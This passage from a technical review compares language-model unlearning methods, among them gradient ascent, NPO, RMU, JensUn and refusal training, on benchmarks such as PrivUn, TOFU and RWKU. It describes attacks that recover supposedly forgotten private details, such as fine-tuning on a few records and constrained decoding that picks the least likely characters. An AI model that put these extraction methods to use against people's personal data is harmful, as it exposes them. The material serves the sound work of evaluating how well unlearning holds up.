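Smoothed gradient ascent adds substitutes without giving ascent a stopping point. For each forget example, the operator finds $K-1$ "normal" examples, which are either similar retain examples, safe text written by GPT-4o mini, or a refusal. If $\ell_f$ is the ordinary loss on the forget example and $\ell_k$ the loss on the $k$-th normal one, the objective is

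$$L_{\text{SGA}} = -\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right)\ell_f \;-\; \frac{r}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\ell_k,$$

where $r$ here is a smoothing rate. The equations in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* disagree about signs, and this version follows the paper's description of its labels. At $r = 0$ the method is gradient ascent, and a negative $r$ trains on the normal examples. With $K = 4$ and $r = -4$, for example, the forget loss has a weight of −4 and each normal loss a weight of 1.

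When the normal examples come from the retain set, no labels change, and this method is gradient difference with a better-matched retain set. It combines gradient ascent with relabelling when the normal examples are refusals. The same formula can therefore belong to one family or both, depending on the data.

The forget loss can still grow without limit. On Harry Potter text, plain ascent raised the perplexity of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 9 to 47, and smoothing with $r=-0.4$ brought it down to 11. On the smaller OPT-2.7B, ascent raised perplexity from 16 to about $10^{71}$, and the best smoothed version only reduced it to 670,000. On MUSE's news articles, smoothing raised the retained-knowledge score from 0 to 1.9. The paper counts this as a pass because the score is no longer zero, but the original model scored 55.

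Smoothing helped more when the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's authors. Forget quality on OPT-2.7B rose from 0.05 to 0.40, while utility stayed about the same. On Llama-2, normal examples from the retain set didn't improve on gradient ascent's forget quality of 0.007, but examples written by GPT-4o mini raised it to 0.27. For that model, the choice of substitute text mattered more than the smoothing rate.

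### JensUn: a refusal with a bounded loss

JensUn, the method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, is closer to refusal training. Its target is the phrase "No idea", repeated to the length of the true answer. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

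The forget term sums this divergence between the model's prediction and each refusal token. The retain term sums the same divergence between the current and original models' predictions on retain data. Unlike cross-entropy, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, for any token.

For a refusal token $s$ with probability $p_s$, the change in the logits works out to

$$\Delta z = \eta\;\frac{p_s}{2}\log\frac{1+p_s}{p_s}\;\big(e(s)-p\big).$$

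JensUn's update is the relabelling update with a multiplier, much as NPO's is the ascent update with a multiplier. JensUn's multiplier shrinks the updates most at the beginning of a run, whereas NPO's shrinks them most at the end. When "unknown" has a probability of 0.02, an ordinary relabelling step raises its logit by 0.98 and a JensUn step raises it by only 0.04. The multiplier grows to 0.35 as the probability of "unknown" approaches 1.

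JensUn is designed to start slowly because, with cross-entropy, the model can take large steps towards the refusal before the retain term has any effect. Both terms in JensUn start near zero and grow together.

The paper tested this on 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, whose answers a Llama model with three billion weights had learned in its original training. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed all 15 rewordings of the question, both with and without other questions placed before them. The win rate compares the unlearned model's general answers with the original's, and 0.5 means equal quality. The last two columns show how many facts the model could recall again after further training on unrelated data or on retain questions.

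| Method (200 steps) | Forget set answered | Retain set answered | Win rate | Forget set after unrelated training | Forget set after retain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60% | 0.50 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 47% | 0.22 | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 59% | 0.37 | 14% | 24% |
| KL divergence | 1% | 51% | 0.36 | 40% | 51% |
| **JensUn** | 0% | 56% | 0.48 | 3% | 23% |

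The KL version appears to use the same refusal, which would make comparing it with JensUn nearly a pure test of the loss. If so, changing the loss while keeping the label greatly improved both answer quality and resistance to recovery. After 400 steps, the figures in the last two columns were both 3% for JensUn, and 43% and 51% for the KL version. The multiplier explains why other answers stay good, but it doesn't obviously explain why the forgotten facts are harder to recover.

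JensUn showed little over-refusal in this test, with only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retain questions being refusals or malformed. It did more harm on RWKU, where the model had to forget ten famous people at once. Correct answers to direct questions about them fell from 79% to 6%, but correct answers to retain questions also fell, from 61% to 42%. Ordinary refusal training hardly changed either figure.

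### Other ways to divide the methods

These mixtures help explain why researchers classify the same methods differently. Chen and colleagues place DPO in the training pipeline, although it needs substitute answers. They also call "Who's Harry Potter?" untargeted although it trains on labels, perhaps because the operator doesn't choose what the model will say. In their January 2026 survey, Lizzo and Heck count gradient ascent, NPO, and FLAT ("forget-data-only loss adjustment") as "data-centric". Their data-centric class covers any change to the training signal, so it contains most of both families.

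The table compares four more informative divisions. UNDIAL's places in the last two rows follow from the definitions of the classes.

| Division | Gradient ascent | Refusal training | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline or data | Pipeline | Data | Both | Pipeline |
| Targeted or untargeted | Untargeted | Targeted | In between | Untargeted |
| Text, distribution or hidden state | Text | Text | Distribution | Hidden state |
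| Removal or suppression | Removal | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression |

Whether a method is targeted should predict what the model outputs. *Unlearning That Lasts* argues that a model tends to print random tokens when its training doesn't define an output, which fits the gibberish from gradient ascent and RMU. DPO with a refusal fits less well, because its training does define an output, but GPT-4o mini judged a third of its answers in the AltPO comparison not sensible.

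Qiu and colleagues divide fine-tuning methods by whether the loss compares text, probability distributions or hidden states. This division predicts what an operator has to prepare, since UNDIAL needs the original model's logits and RMU needs its hidden states. It is a poor guide to behaviour, because it puts gradient ascent and refusal training in the same class. The simpler division between methods that target outputs and methods that target hidden states does predict RMU's resistance to searches for a prompt that reveals the unlearned information.

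In the results above, removal survived further training less well than suppression, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues' division between the two would suggest. Models recovered far more facts after unlearning with gradient difference, which is meant to remove them, than with JensUn, which trains a refusal. They also recovered less after SHRED than after NPO. Both results come from the papers that introduced the better-performing methods, JensUn and SHRED.

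There is also evidence that ascent doesn't remove much. Ren and colleagues describe experiments on TOFU in which the hidden states for forgotten questions moved away from those for both retained and never-seen questions, so the model could evidently still recognize the forgotten material. When a prompt contained a forgotten question next to an ordinary one, the model often failed the ordinary one too, as if the forgotten name were a signal to answer badly.

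The two-family division better predicts whether a model can still use a forgotten fact when someone supplies it. For example, a person may want an assistant to read a document containing their address even after the model has unlearned that address. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* by putting the true answer in the prompt after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors. On Gemma-2B, a small Google model, ascent, gradient difference and RMU brought performance close to zero. NPO and UNDIAL did better, but both still lost more than 15%. On Qwen3-8B, only UNDIAL, of six methods, avoided a large drop.

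Peng and colleagues describe UNDIAL as relabelling and credit its advantage to training towards a new answer instead of penalizing the old one. UNDIAL also caused less forgetting than RMU and NPO when the prompt didn't contain the answer, so some of its advantage may reflect weaker unlearning. The weakness of the other methods can also be fixed. Adding a KL term that preserves the original model's answers when the fact is in the prompt raised RMU's score from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen, with little change in forgetting.

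The division is also useful in practice, because an operator who has already deleted the true answers can still use pure relabelling, but not DPO, AltPO, UNDIAL or SHRED. JensUn needs only the length of the true answer.

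## How the two families compare on personal data

PrivUn is the broadest comparison of the two families on personal data. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark to test 19 method variants on private details from Enron's emails. They conclude that training-pipeline manipulation protects such details more reliably than data manipulation. Their figures support this for direct questions to one model. But after brief fine-tuning, nearly all the methods in both families leak about as much as the original model.

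### The three tests

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for five passes on news articles and Enron records. Each Enron record is a prompt-answer pair like the one about Mira Holt's address. The reported percentages imply about 4,100 records. In the main comparison, each method could use only 20% of them, the roughly 820 "listed" records. The rest are "unlisted".

The first test is a direct question. In the second, a few worked examples come before the question in the prompt. In the third, the question comes after the model has been fine-tuned on 50 examples for three or ten passes, which someone could do with a downloaded model or through a company's fine-tuning service. A record counts as leaked if the model's answer contains the exact detail. To measure retained ability, Chen and colleagues asked the model questions about the news articles and scored the word overlap between its answers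 and the correct ones.

They left out Min-K, a common test of whether a text was in the training data, because it could not distinguish the original model from an unlearned one. It scored 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 on the unlearned one, both below the 0.5 expected from chance.

The table shows leakage of the listed records for each method without a retain term. For the original and retrained models, it covers all the records.

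| Model | Direct question | With examples | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning passes | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.53% | 29.94% | 60.60% | 3 | 27.4 |
| Retrained model | 0.02% | 4.95% | 13.14% | 3 | 26.7 |
| **Training pipeline** | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 0.49% | 54.27% | 10 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.24% | 56.83% | 3 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.00% | 30.61% | 65.98% | 10 | 10.0 |
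| Task vector | 2.92% | 12.68% | 66.10% | 3 | 26.5 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.32% | 10 | 8.4 |
| **Data** | | | | | |
| Random labels | 12.32% | 37.32% | 65.85% | 3 | 29.3 |
| Random mapping | 30.73% | 38.05% | 25.85% | 3 | 29.1 |
| Refusals | 16.71% | 32.56% | 67.68% | 3 | 29.0 |
| "Who's Harry Potter?" | 1.59% | 22.68% | 66.71% | 3 | 28.8 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, direct questions could still extract only about four of the 820 listed records. The two methods' results are similar partly because Chen and colleagues set NPO's $\beta$ to 0.1, which keeps its updates close to those of gradient ascent for most of a run.

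Random mapping, which shuffles the real answers among the prompts, doubled the leakage. Chen and colleagues write that random labels and refusals also made the model leak more than before, but their figures show slightly less leakage with random labels and only a small increase with refusals.

The "Who's Harry Potter?" variant samples answers from the probability mixture used in the MUSE benchmark and then trains the model on them. The resulting model leaked far less than those trained with the other data methods when asked directly, but it revealed nearly a quarter of the listed records when given worked examples.

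DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal, and that model also leaked nothing until it was given examples. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that targeted methods, which specify a replacement answer, are more brittle than untargeted ones. But when half the records were listed, the DPO model leaked nothing in the test with examples, and its score on news questions fell to zero. Models trained on random labels, a method they class as untargeted, leaked more than the DPO models in this test at both sizes.

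### What the two retain terms did

Chen and colleagues also ran most methods with a retain term, either the ordinary loss on news data or a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Each cell shows direct leakage of the listed records, then the score on news questions.

| Method | No retain term | Ordinary retain loss | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% / 26.7 | 0.24% / 27.6 | 12.20% / 27.4 |
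| NPO | 0.49% / 23.8 | 0.37% / 24.6 | 12.20% / 27.4 |
| DPO | 0.00% / 10.0 | 0.00% / 10.0 | 0.00% / 11.7 |
| Random labels | 12.32% / 29.3 | 12.44% / 31.3 | – |
| Random mapping | 30.73% / 29.1 | 40.73% / 32.3 | – |
| Refusals | 16.71% / 29.0 | 21.83% / 33.5 | – |
| "Who's Harry Potter?" | 1.59% / 28.8 | 0.98% / 27.5 | – |

Gradient ascent and NPO leaked at least 25 times as much with the KL term as without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL term protects the pathways through which the model retrieves private details. A simpler explanation is that the runs with the KL term hardly changed the model. In those runs, the two methods leaked identical amounts in the first two tests and scored exactly the same as the original model on news questions.

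The results with half the records listed support the same conclusion. Across listed and unlisted records combined, all four runs with a KL term leaked 12.94% when asked directly and about 32.5% with examples. Two different losses applied to two different forget sets would be unlikely to give the same totals if they had changed the model much.

This could have resulted from how Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings. They picked the settings that best preserved ability on a validation set, which favors changing the model very little. If they had also selected for forgetting, the KL term might have done much better. On GPT-2 Large, the second model they tested, ascent with a KL term leaked nothing when asked directly and scored 8.9 on news questions, while plain ascent scored zero.

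Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, also suppressed private details with ascent and a KL term. Their model gave nonsensical answers when asked for postcodes it was meant to forget, so a KL term alone does not prevent ascent from working.

These nearly unchanged models also give a rough idea of the measurement error. They leaked 12.94% when asked directly and 32.5% when given examples, compared with the reported 14.53% and 29.94% for the original model. Differences of two or three points between methods therefore mean little, including the small drop with random labels and the small rise with refusals.

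The ordinary retain loss had little effect on ascent and NPO when 20% of the records were listed. When half were listed, it raised ascent's score on news questions from 26.0 to 29.0, but leakage after fine-tuning also rose, from 31% to 40%. The retain loss increased direct leakage for refusals and random mapping. One plausible reason is that further training on real answers made the model more likely to answer questions in general.

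### How much the family explains

Across all 19 variants, direct leakage of the listed records averaged 2.6% for training-pipeline methods and 17.2% for data methods. After fine-tuning, the averages rose to 58.0% and 60.8%, respectively. Recovery varied much more within each family than between them, ranging from 18% to 70% for training-pipeline methods and from 26% to 68% for data methods.

Even for direct questions, whether a method moves the model away from the true private text is a better guide to leakage than the method's family. Ascent, NPO, DPO, task vectors and RMU all do this, as does "Who's Harry Potter?" through its overtrained copy. Every variant of these methods leaked less than 5% on Llama, except the ascent and NPO runs with a KL term. Random labels and refusals never use the true answer, and random mapping uses it as the label for somebody else. Variants of these three methods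 leaked between about 10% and 41%.

This matches the earlier calculation for a single prediction, in which a substitute label did little to push the true answer below wrong answers other than the substitute. Penalizing the true answer therefore seems to matter more than whether the operator changes the loss or the labels.

The direct test gave different results on GPT-2 Large. The original model leaked 11.33%. Ascent, NPO, random labels and refusals all reduced this to zero for the listed records, and only random mapping still leaked noticeably, at 4% to 6%. The difference between the families on Llama may therefore depend on the model or the training settings.

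The GPT-2 results need some caution because several match the Llama results exactly. With half the records listed, refusals leaked 32.91% of the listed records and 32.96% of the unlisted ones in the test with examples, on both models. "Who's Harry Potter?" leaked 18.97% and 19.99% on both. Two such different models are unlikely to give the same results to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the matching figures are probably copying errors.

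Chen and colleagues also tried five methods on 424 questions about the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors. Again, 20% of the records were listed.

| Model | Direct, listed | Direct, unlisted | After fine-tuning, listed | After fine-tuning, unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.45% (all) | – | 41.75% (all) | – |
| Retrained model | 0.00% (all) | – | 2.13% (all) | – |
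| Gradient ascent | 0.00% | 0.00% | 26.19% | 8.82% |
| NPO | 5.95% | 5.88% | 38.10% | 17.35% |
| DPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 32.14% | 12.35% |
| Random mapping | 10.71% | 0.29% | 35.71% | 3.53% |
| **Refusals** | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.38% | 7.06% |

Refusals did better than NPO in every column and about as well as gradient ascent, with a difference of one record out of 84 in recovery of the listed records. Even random mapping, the worst method on the Enron data, cut direct leakage to a quarter of the original model's. As on the Enron data, forgotten details returned after fine-tuning, but the ranking of the two families did not carry over, although Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent.

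### What a recovery rate measures

The original Enron model, which had not undergone unlearning, leaked about four times as many records after fine-tuning as when prompted directly. Much of what fine-tuning brings out is therefore information that the original model held but did not normally output. Thirteen of the 19 unlearned models leaked more of the listed records after fine-tuning than the original did.

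Some of the recovered details may be guesses. A model can work out Mira Holt's address from her name and the company's usual pattern, which it can learn from 50 examples. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in 32 languages. They scored the overlap between each address and its prompt from 0 to 1. The addresses their largest model reproduced from preceding text had an average overlap of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it did not reproduce. When the prompt gave few clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

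The retrained Llama model never saw the emails, so most of its 13.14% probably comes from guessing. Guessing may also explain why fine-tuning recovery is nearly useless as a measure of memory on GPT-2 Large, where the retrained model reached 42.07% and the original only 46.72%. Both of those GPT-2 models had ten passes of fine-tuning, while the original and retrained Llama models had three. The Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent and RMU also had ten, so the three-pass baseline may be too low for comparison with them.

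On Llama, guessing can't explain the 47-point difference between the original and retrained models. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that fine-tuning recovers real memories. They trained models on Enron names and addresses, then on Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer of the addresses. Next, they had the models generate answers to similar questions and fine-tuned them on the answers to which they assigned the highest probability. In one comparison, the resulting weight changes raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model trained on the target addresses, but the same changes produced no gain in a matched model that had not been trained on those addresses.

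This attack was much less effective after NPO, and also when the links between names and details were arbitrary. But Chen and colleagues recovered 57% of the listed records after NPO, so an attack's success may depend on the attacker's training data. An attacker with 50 genuine records could recover far more than one with only the model's own guesses.

A few of the recovery rates are hard to explain. After fine-tuning, the rate for random mapping was 25.85%, lower than its leak rate when asked directly. With the ordinary retain loss added, the rate was 65.12%, and with half the records listed it was 62.46%. Ascent and NPO with a KL term behaved identically in the first two tests with half the records listed, but their recovery rates were 64% and 38%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unstable and sensitive to the fine-tuning examples. They average three runs but report no spread,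 so the low figure for random mapping is poor evidence that the method resists recovery.

### Shallow forgetting

Chen and colleagues call forgetting shallow when a model doesn't output a detail under direct questioning but does after fine-tuning. They measure shallowness by the gap between the leakage rates in these two tests, and 15 of the 19 methods had a gap of more than 50 points. But the original model has a gap of 46 points, so a method that did nothing would look almost as shallow as most of the others. The 15 include the methods with a KL term that left the model nearly unchanged.

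Comparing recovery with both reference models is more informative. If $r$ is a method's leakage after fine-tuning, the share of the recoverable memory it removed is roughly

$$\frac{60.60 - r}{60.60 - 13.14}.$$

With 20% of the records listed, this comes to 13% for gradient ascent, 8% for NPO and 89% for RMU. The figure for gradient ascent rises to 63% when half the records are listed. RMU also severely damaged the model's answers about the news. Representation anchoring avoided that damage but allowed more recovery.

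The TOFU results are cleaner evidence of shallow forgetting because fine-tuning did not increase the original model's leakage. Refusals and gradient ascent both cut direct leakage to zero, but after fine-tuning, more than a quarter of the listed details leaked again, compared with 2% for the retrained model.

To find out where the information remained, Chen and colleagues compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models layer by layer. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same texts as similar to one another. At a given layer, let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of texts in the original model, calculated after subtracting the average hidden state, and let $K'$ be the same table for the unlearned model. In its common linear form,

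$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert},$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A score of 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern.

Data methods stayed close to 1 at most of the 28 layers. NPO stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 and then dropped sharply. RMU fell to 0.83 at layer 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that most methods alter how the model produces its output while leaving private information in the middle layers.

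This fits the recovery rates, but CKA measures how much the hidden states changed, not what information they contain. A model that had truly forgotten a few thousand addresses might still have hidden states similar to the original's on most texts. A low score can also reflect general damage, as it probably does for RMU. A more direct test would be to try to read the private details out of the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) builds on this idea with PARS, which trains a model to resist such attempts, and reports better resistance to relearning than with existing methods.

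The output probabilities can also reveal hidden details without fine-tuning. Hu, Tian and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 people. After making the model unlearn some of these details, they gave it the beginning of the answer and allowed only characters that could form a valid one.

One attack on models unlearned with gradient ascent chose the *least* likely valid character at each step. It recovered about 97% of the postcodes from the model trained with ascent and a KL term, although that model's ordinary answers contained no postcodes. Ascent had made each true character less likely than the alternatives, so its low probability identified it as clearly as a high one would have.

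When the most likely valid character was chosen instead for models trained to refuse, their average error fell from 82% to 3% on birth years and from 47% to 13% on postcodes. Training the models to refuse had hidden the true answer without making it less likely than the other possible answers.

Choosing the most likely valid character recovered little extra from models unlearned with NPO, but a search that kept many candidate postcodes came closer to the true ones than the same number of random guesses. Choosing the least likely characters from a retrained model gave roughly chance results. Methods from both families had therefore left the details in the model, but in different places in its ranking of possible answers.

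### Forgetting that spreads to unlisted records

On the Enron data, unlisted records became about as hard to extract as listed ones, which Chen and colleagues call the ripple effect. Gradient ascent reduced direct leakage to 0.49% for the listed records and 0.43% for the unlisted ones, and recovery after fine-tuning was 54% and 55%. Listing only 5% of the records brought direct leakage below 1% in both groups.

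Forgetting did not spread between people who had emailed each other. A record's position in the email network had almost no correlation with how much the model forgot it ($r = -0.05$). Similarity of hidden states predicted forgetting only a little better, reaching a correlation of 0.36 at the last hidden layer.

Gradient similarity was the best predictor of how much the model forgot about an unlisted record $x$. Similarity here is the dot product of the record's loss gradient $g(x)$ and the average gradient $\bar g$ of the listed records, and forgetting is the drop in the log-probability of the record's private detail. The correlation between the two was 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.

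A correlation of this kind is partly built into the method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use the same approximation as Wang and colleagues' gradient effect, which for a small ascent step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\text{forgetting score}(x) \approx \eta\; g(x)\cdot \bar g.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient similarity multiplied by the step size. The result shows that a one-step approximation remains useful over a whole run, but it doesn't explain why two people's records have similar gradients.

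The last layer of weights suggests an answer. For two predictions with inputs $h$ and $h'$ to that layer, probabilities $p$ and $p'$, and true tokens $t$ and $t'$, the dot product of the gradients is

$$(h\cdot h')\;\Big(\big(p-e(t)\big)\cdot\big(p'-e(t')\big)\Big).$$

The first factor is large because all the questions follow one template. The second depends on the answers. Suppose the model predicts the same probabilities over four tokens for Mira Holt's office and a colleague's, with 0.70 on "Houston" and 0.08 on "Dallas". If both work in Houston, the second factor is 0.14, so ascent on Mira's record also lowers the probability of the colleague's true answer. If the colleague works in Dallas instead, the factor is −0.24, and ascent raises that probability.

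Shared wording, such as a common first name or a company's email domain, could therefore cause much of the spread. The calculation also allows for the opposite effect, which Chen and colleagues found for one well-connected address. Its forgetting score was −3.74, so unlearning made it about 42 times as likely.

The researchers use gradient similarity to choose which records to train on. Gradient ascent on the 10% of records whose gradients were most similar to the average gradient left 32% recoverable after fine-tuning, about the same as gradient ascent on a random half of the records. This could save computation, but calculating the average requires the complete forget set, which the researchers otherwise assume the operator doesn't have. Records with large gradients also cause larger updates, so part of the benefit may come simply from stronger training.

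It is also unclear whether the spread is selective, because the retain set consisted of news articles and couldn't show whether the model had also forgotten addresses it was supposed to keep. Kim and colleagues tested a similar question on TOFU by training a model on ten facts about each of 20 authors, then using gradient ascent on only five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the targeted answers had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31. It was 0.62 for the five omitted facts about the same authors and 0.66 for facts about other authors, which the model should have kept, so nearly all the spread to the omitted facts was general damage.

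They also found that asking the model to forget facts it had never learned did further harm. When they added five such facts per author, the probability for the other authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. This could affect the Enron comparison, because about 40% of the records did not appear in the original model's answers even after fine-tuning, and the model may never have memorized some of them.

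Exact removal can also expose other people's data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron addresses inserted. They removed every address they could extract, retrained the model from its starting point and tried the same 25,000 prompts again. The new model revealed other addresses, which the first model had been close to memorizing. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of removal.

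Training on one person's address could also make another person's address extractable. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses that became extractable only some time after the model had seen them. When they repeated the training without text that contained matching names, only 10 of them became extractable. This may help explain why random mapping did poorly, since it keeps training the model on real addresses with many such overlaps. But they did not test approximate unlearning, and they leave open whether it exposes other people's addresses in the same way.

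## Whether the ranking holds on other tasks and tests

Several other studies have compared methods from both families on the same test, and they don't agree on a ranking. Training-pipeline manipulation did better on PrivUn's direct questions about Enron emails. On RWKU's famous people, gradient ascent also removed less of the knowledge the model was meant to keep than training on invented facts did, but in the honesty study the methods that disrupt hidden states rarely led a model to admit ignorance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the model learned the facts, the format of the training text, how the researchers calculated the score and how they tuned each method.

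### Facts from the original training and from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, compared gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, using a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Most earlier evaluations had checked only whether a model still gave the forgotten answers. Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether the facts were still in the weights, so they retrained each unlearned model on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested it on another 157. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, so the retraining could bring back a memory but not teach the tested facts. Their measure was

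$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

RMU, gradient difference and random answers all had recovery rates of at least 88% on facts from the model's original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events. On the birth years of invented people, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, the rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods.

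These recovery rates include lucky guesses, since every question had four options. A recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, and a model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining. Gradient difference and random answers therefore left almost no knowledge that this test could detect. At the high end, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 53%, which keeps about 79% of the original model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

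The difference between the families explains little of this pattern. Gradient difference and random answers belong to different families but gave similar results, while RMU did worse on the birth years than gradient difference, which is in the same family. Where the facts came from mattered more than the family of the method. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

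The test covered only one set of fine-tuned facts, and its result had already changed once. Retraining did bring the facts back in an early version of the data, in which some names appeared twice with different birth years. The Enron details in PrivUn also came from fine-tuning, but most of those the original model could reveal returned after being unlearned with gradient ascent. Facts from original training are not always recoverable. Few returned after unlearning with JensUn, although its test didn't retrain the model on other forgotten facts.

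The format of the forget set can also reverse a ranking. Deeb and Roger normally unlearned from plain sentences and tested with multiple-choice questions. When they varied the format on WMDP, gradient difference did best if the forget set used the same multiple-choice format as the test and the loss covered only the answers. RMU did better than gradient difference when the forget set was related to the test questions but didn't necessarily contain their answers. So a benchmark may favour gradient difference if it supplies exact questions and answers, or RMU if it supplies only documents.

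### How the score changes the order

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors, using a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights. The forgetting score is higher when the model retains less of the true answers. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches the retrained model on four membership tests, which are meant to detect whether a text was in the training data. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. The paper also gives a ranking that leaves out privacy.

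| Method | What it changes | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | Loss | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | **0.53** | 0.49 |
| RMU | Loss | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | Both | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | Both | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | Loss | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
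| Refusals, ordinary loss | Labels | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Refusals, DPO | Both | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | Loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | **0.87** |

Gradient difference ranks last when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. It erased so much that the model no longer resembled one that had never seen the authors. The score without privacy rewards forgetting too much, since it would rank even the retrained model, the standard of comparison, behind six of the eight methods. (The paper reports 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but the formula without privacy gives 0.47.)

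Refusal training with the ordinary loss is the only pure relabelling method in the table, and even its best settings produced little forgetting. The score puts it at a disadvantage because the forgetting measures are based on how the model treats the true answer or a paraphrase of it, not on what the model says when asked. That is reasonable if the goal is to remove the information, but it underrates refusals if the goal is only to keep ordinary users from seeing it.

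Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure told the two groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Truth ratio scored 0.95, extraction strength 0.92 and word overlap 0.79. For unlearned models, they also compared how fast each measure rose after brief retraining on the forget set:

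$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta m_{\text{retrained}}}{\Delta m_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right),$$

where $\Delta m$ is the change in the measure. A value of 0.5 means that the unlearned model's score rose twice as much as the retrained model's, so the measure had probably missed knowledge that was still there. Word overlap scored 0.48 and extraction strength 0.68.

Extraction strength was the best of the 12 measures overall. The four membership tests separated the two groups of models well but scored lowest on combined robustness to retraining and weight compression. The ranking that puts SimNPO first therefore depends heavily on the least robust measures in the study.

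### Relabelling text from the original training

*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) compared seven methods on text from the original training data of Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights. Two relabel every token, one with a random token from the vocabulary and the other with the model's most likely token apart from the true one. The other five are gradient ascent alone and four combinations of ascent with a retain term. The target was the original model's accuracy on unseen text of the same kind, rather than a retrained model's accuracy.

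The table shows results for 2,000 code files and 100 books. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly. In the membership column, 50 means a test cannot distinguish forgotten text from unseen text. General ability is the average of four benchmarks.

| Method | Code: accuracy | Code: membership | Code: general ability | Books: accuracy | Books: membership | Books: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
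| Original model | 80.7 | 81.9 | 45.5 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 45.5 |
| Target (unseen text) | 72.9 | – | – | 50.7 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 78.2 | 74.3 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 44.9 |
| Ascent with similar retain text | 76.9 | 76.8 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| Random tokens | 78.0 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 51.9 | 63.7 | 44.3 |
| Runner-up tokens | 75.1 | 79.5 | 42.7 | 52.1 | 63.6 | 44.8 |

On code, runner-up labels came closest to the target accuracy, but gradient ascent did better on the membership test and preserved more general ability. Ascent raised the average loss on the code slightly more than runner-up labels did, yet changed fewer of the model's top guesses. This fits the calculation for a single prediction, in which ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely and so raises the loss without changing the top guess. A runner-up label instead raises the probability of the token most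 likely to overtake the true one.

The differences between the methods were smaller on books. The methods couldn't be distinguished on a third data set, of 500 arXiv papers, because the original model predicted those papers no better than unseen ones (69.0% in both cases), so there was almost nothing to unlearn.

### Hundreds of requests in a row

A method that handles one request well may still fail when requests keep arriving. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, applied up to 300 successive requests to models that had learned invented personal, copyrighted and harmful text through fine-tuning. They scored forgetting by closeness to a retrained model:

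$$\text{forgetting score} = \max\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{retrained}}}-1\right|\right),$$

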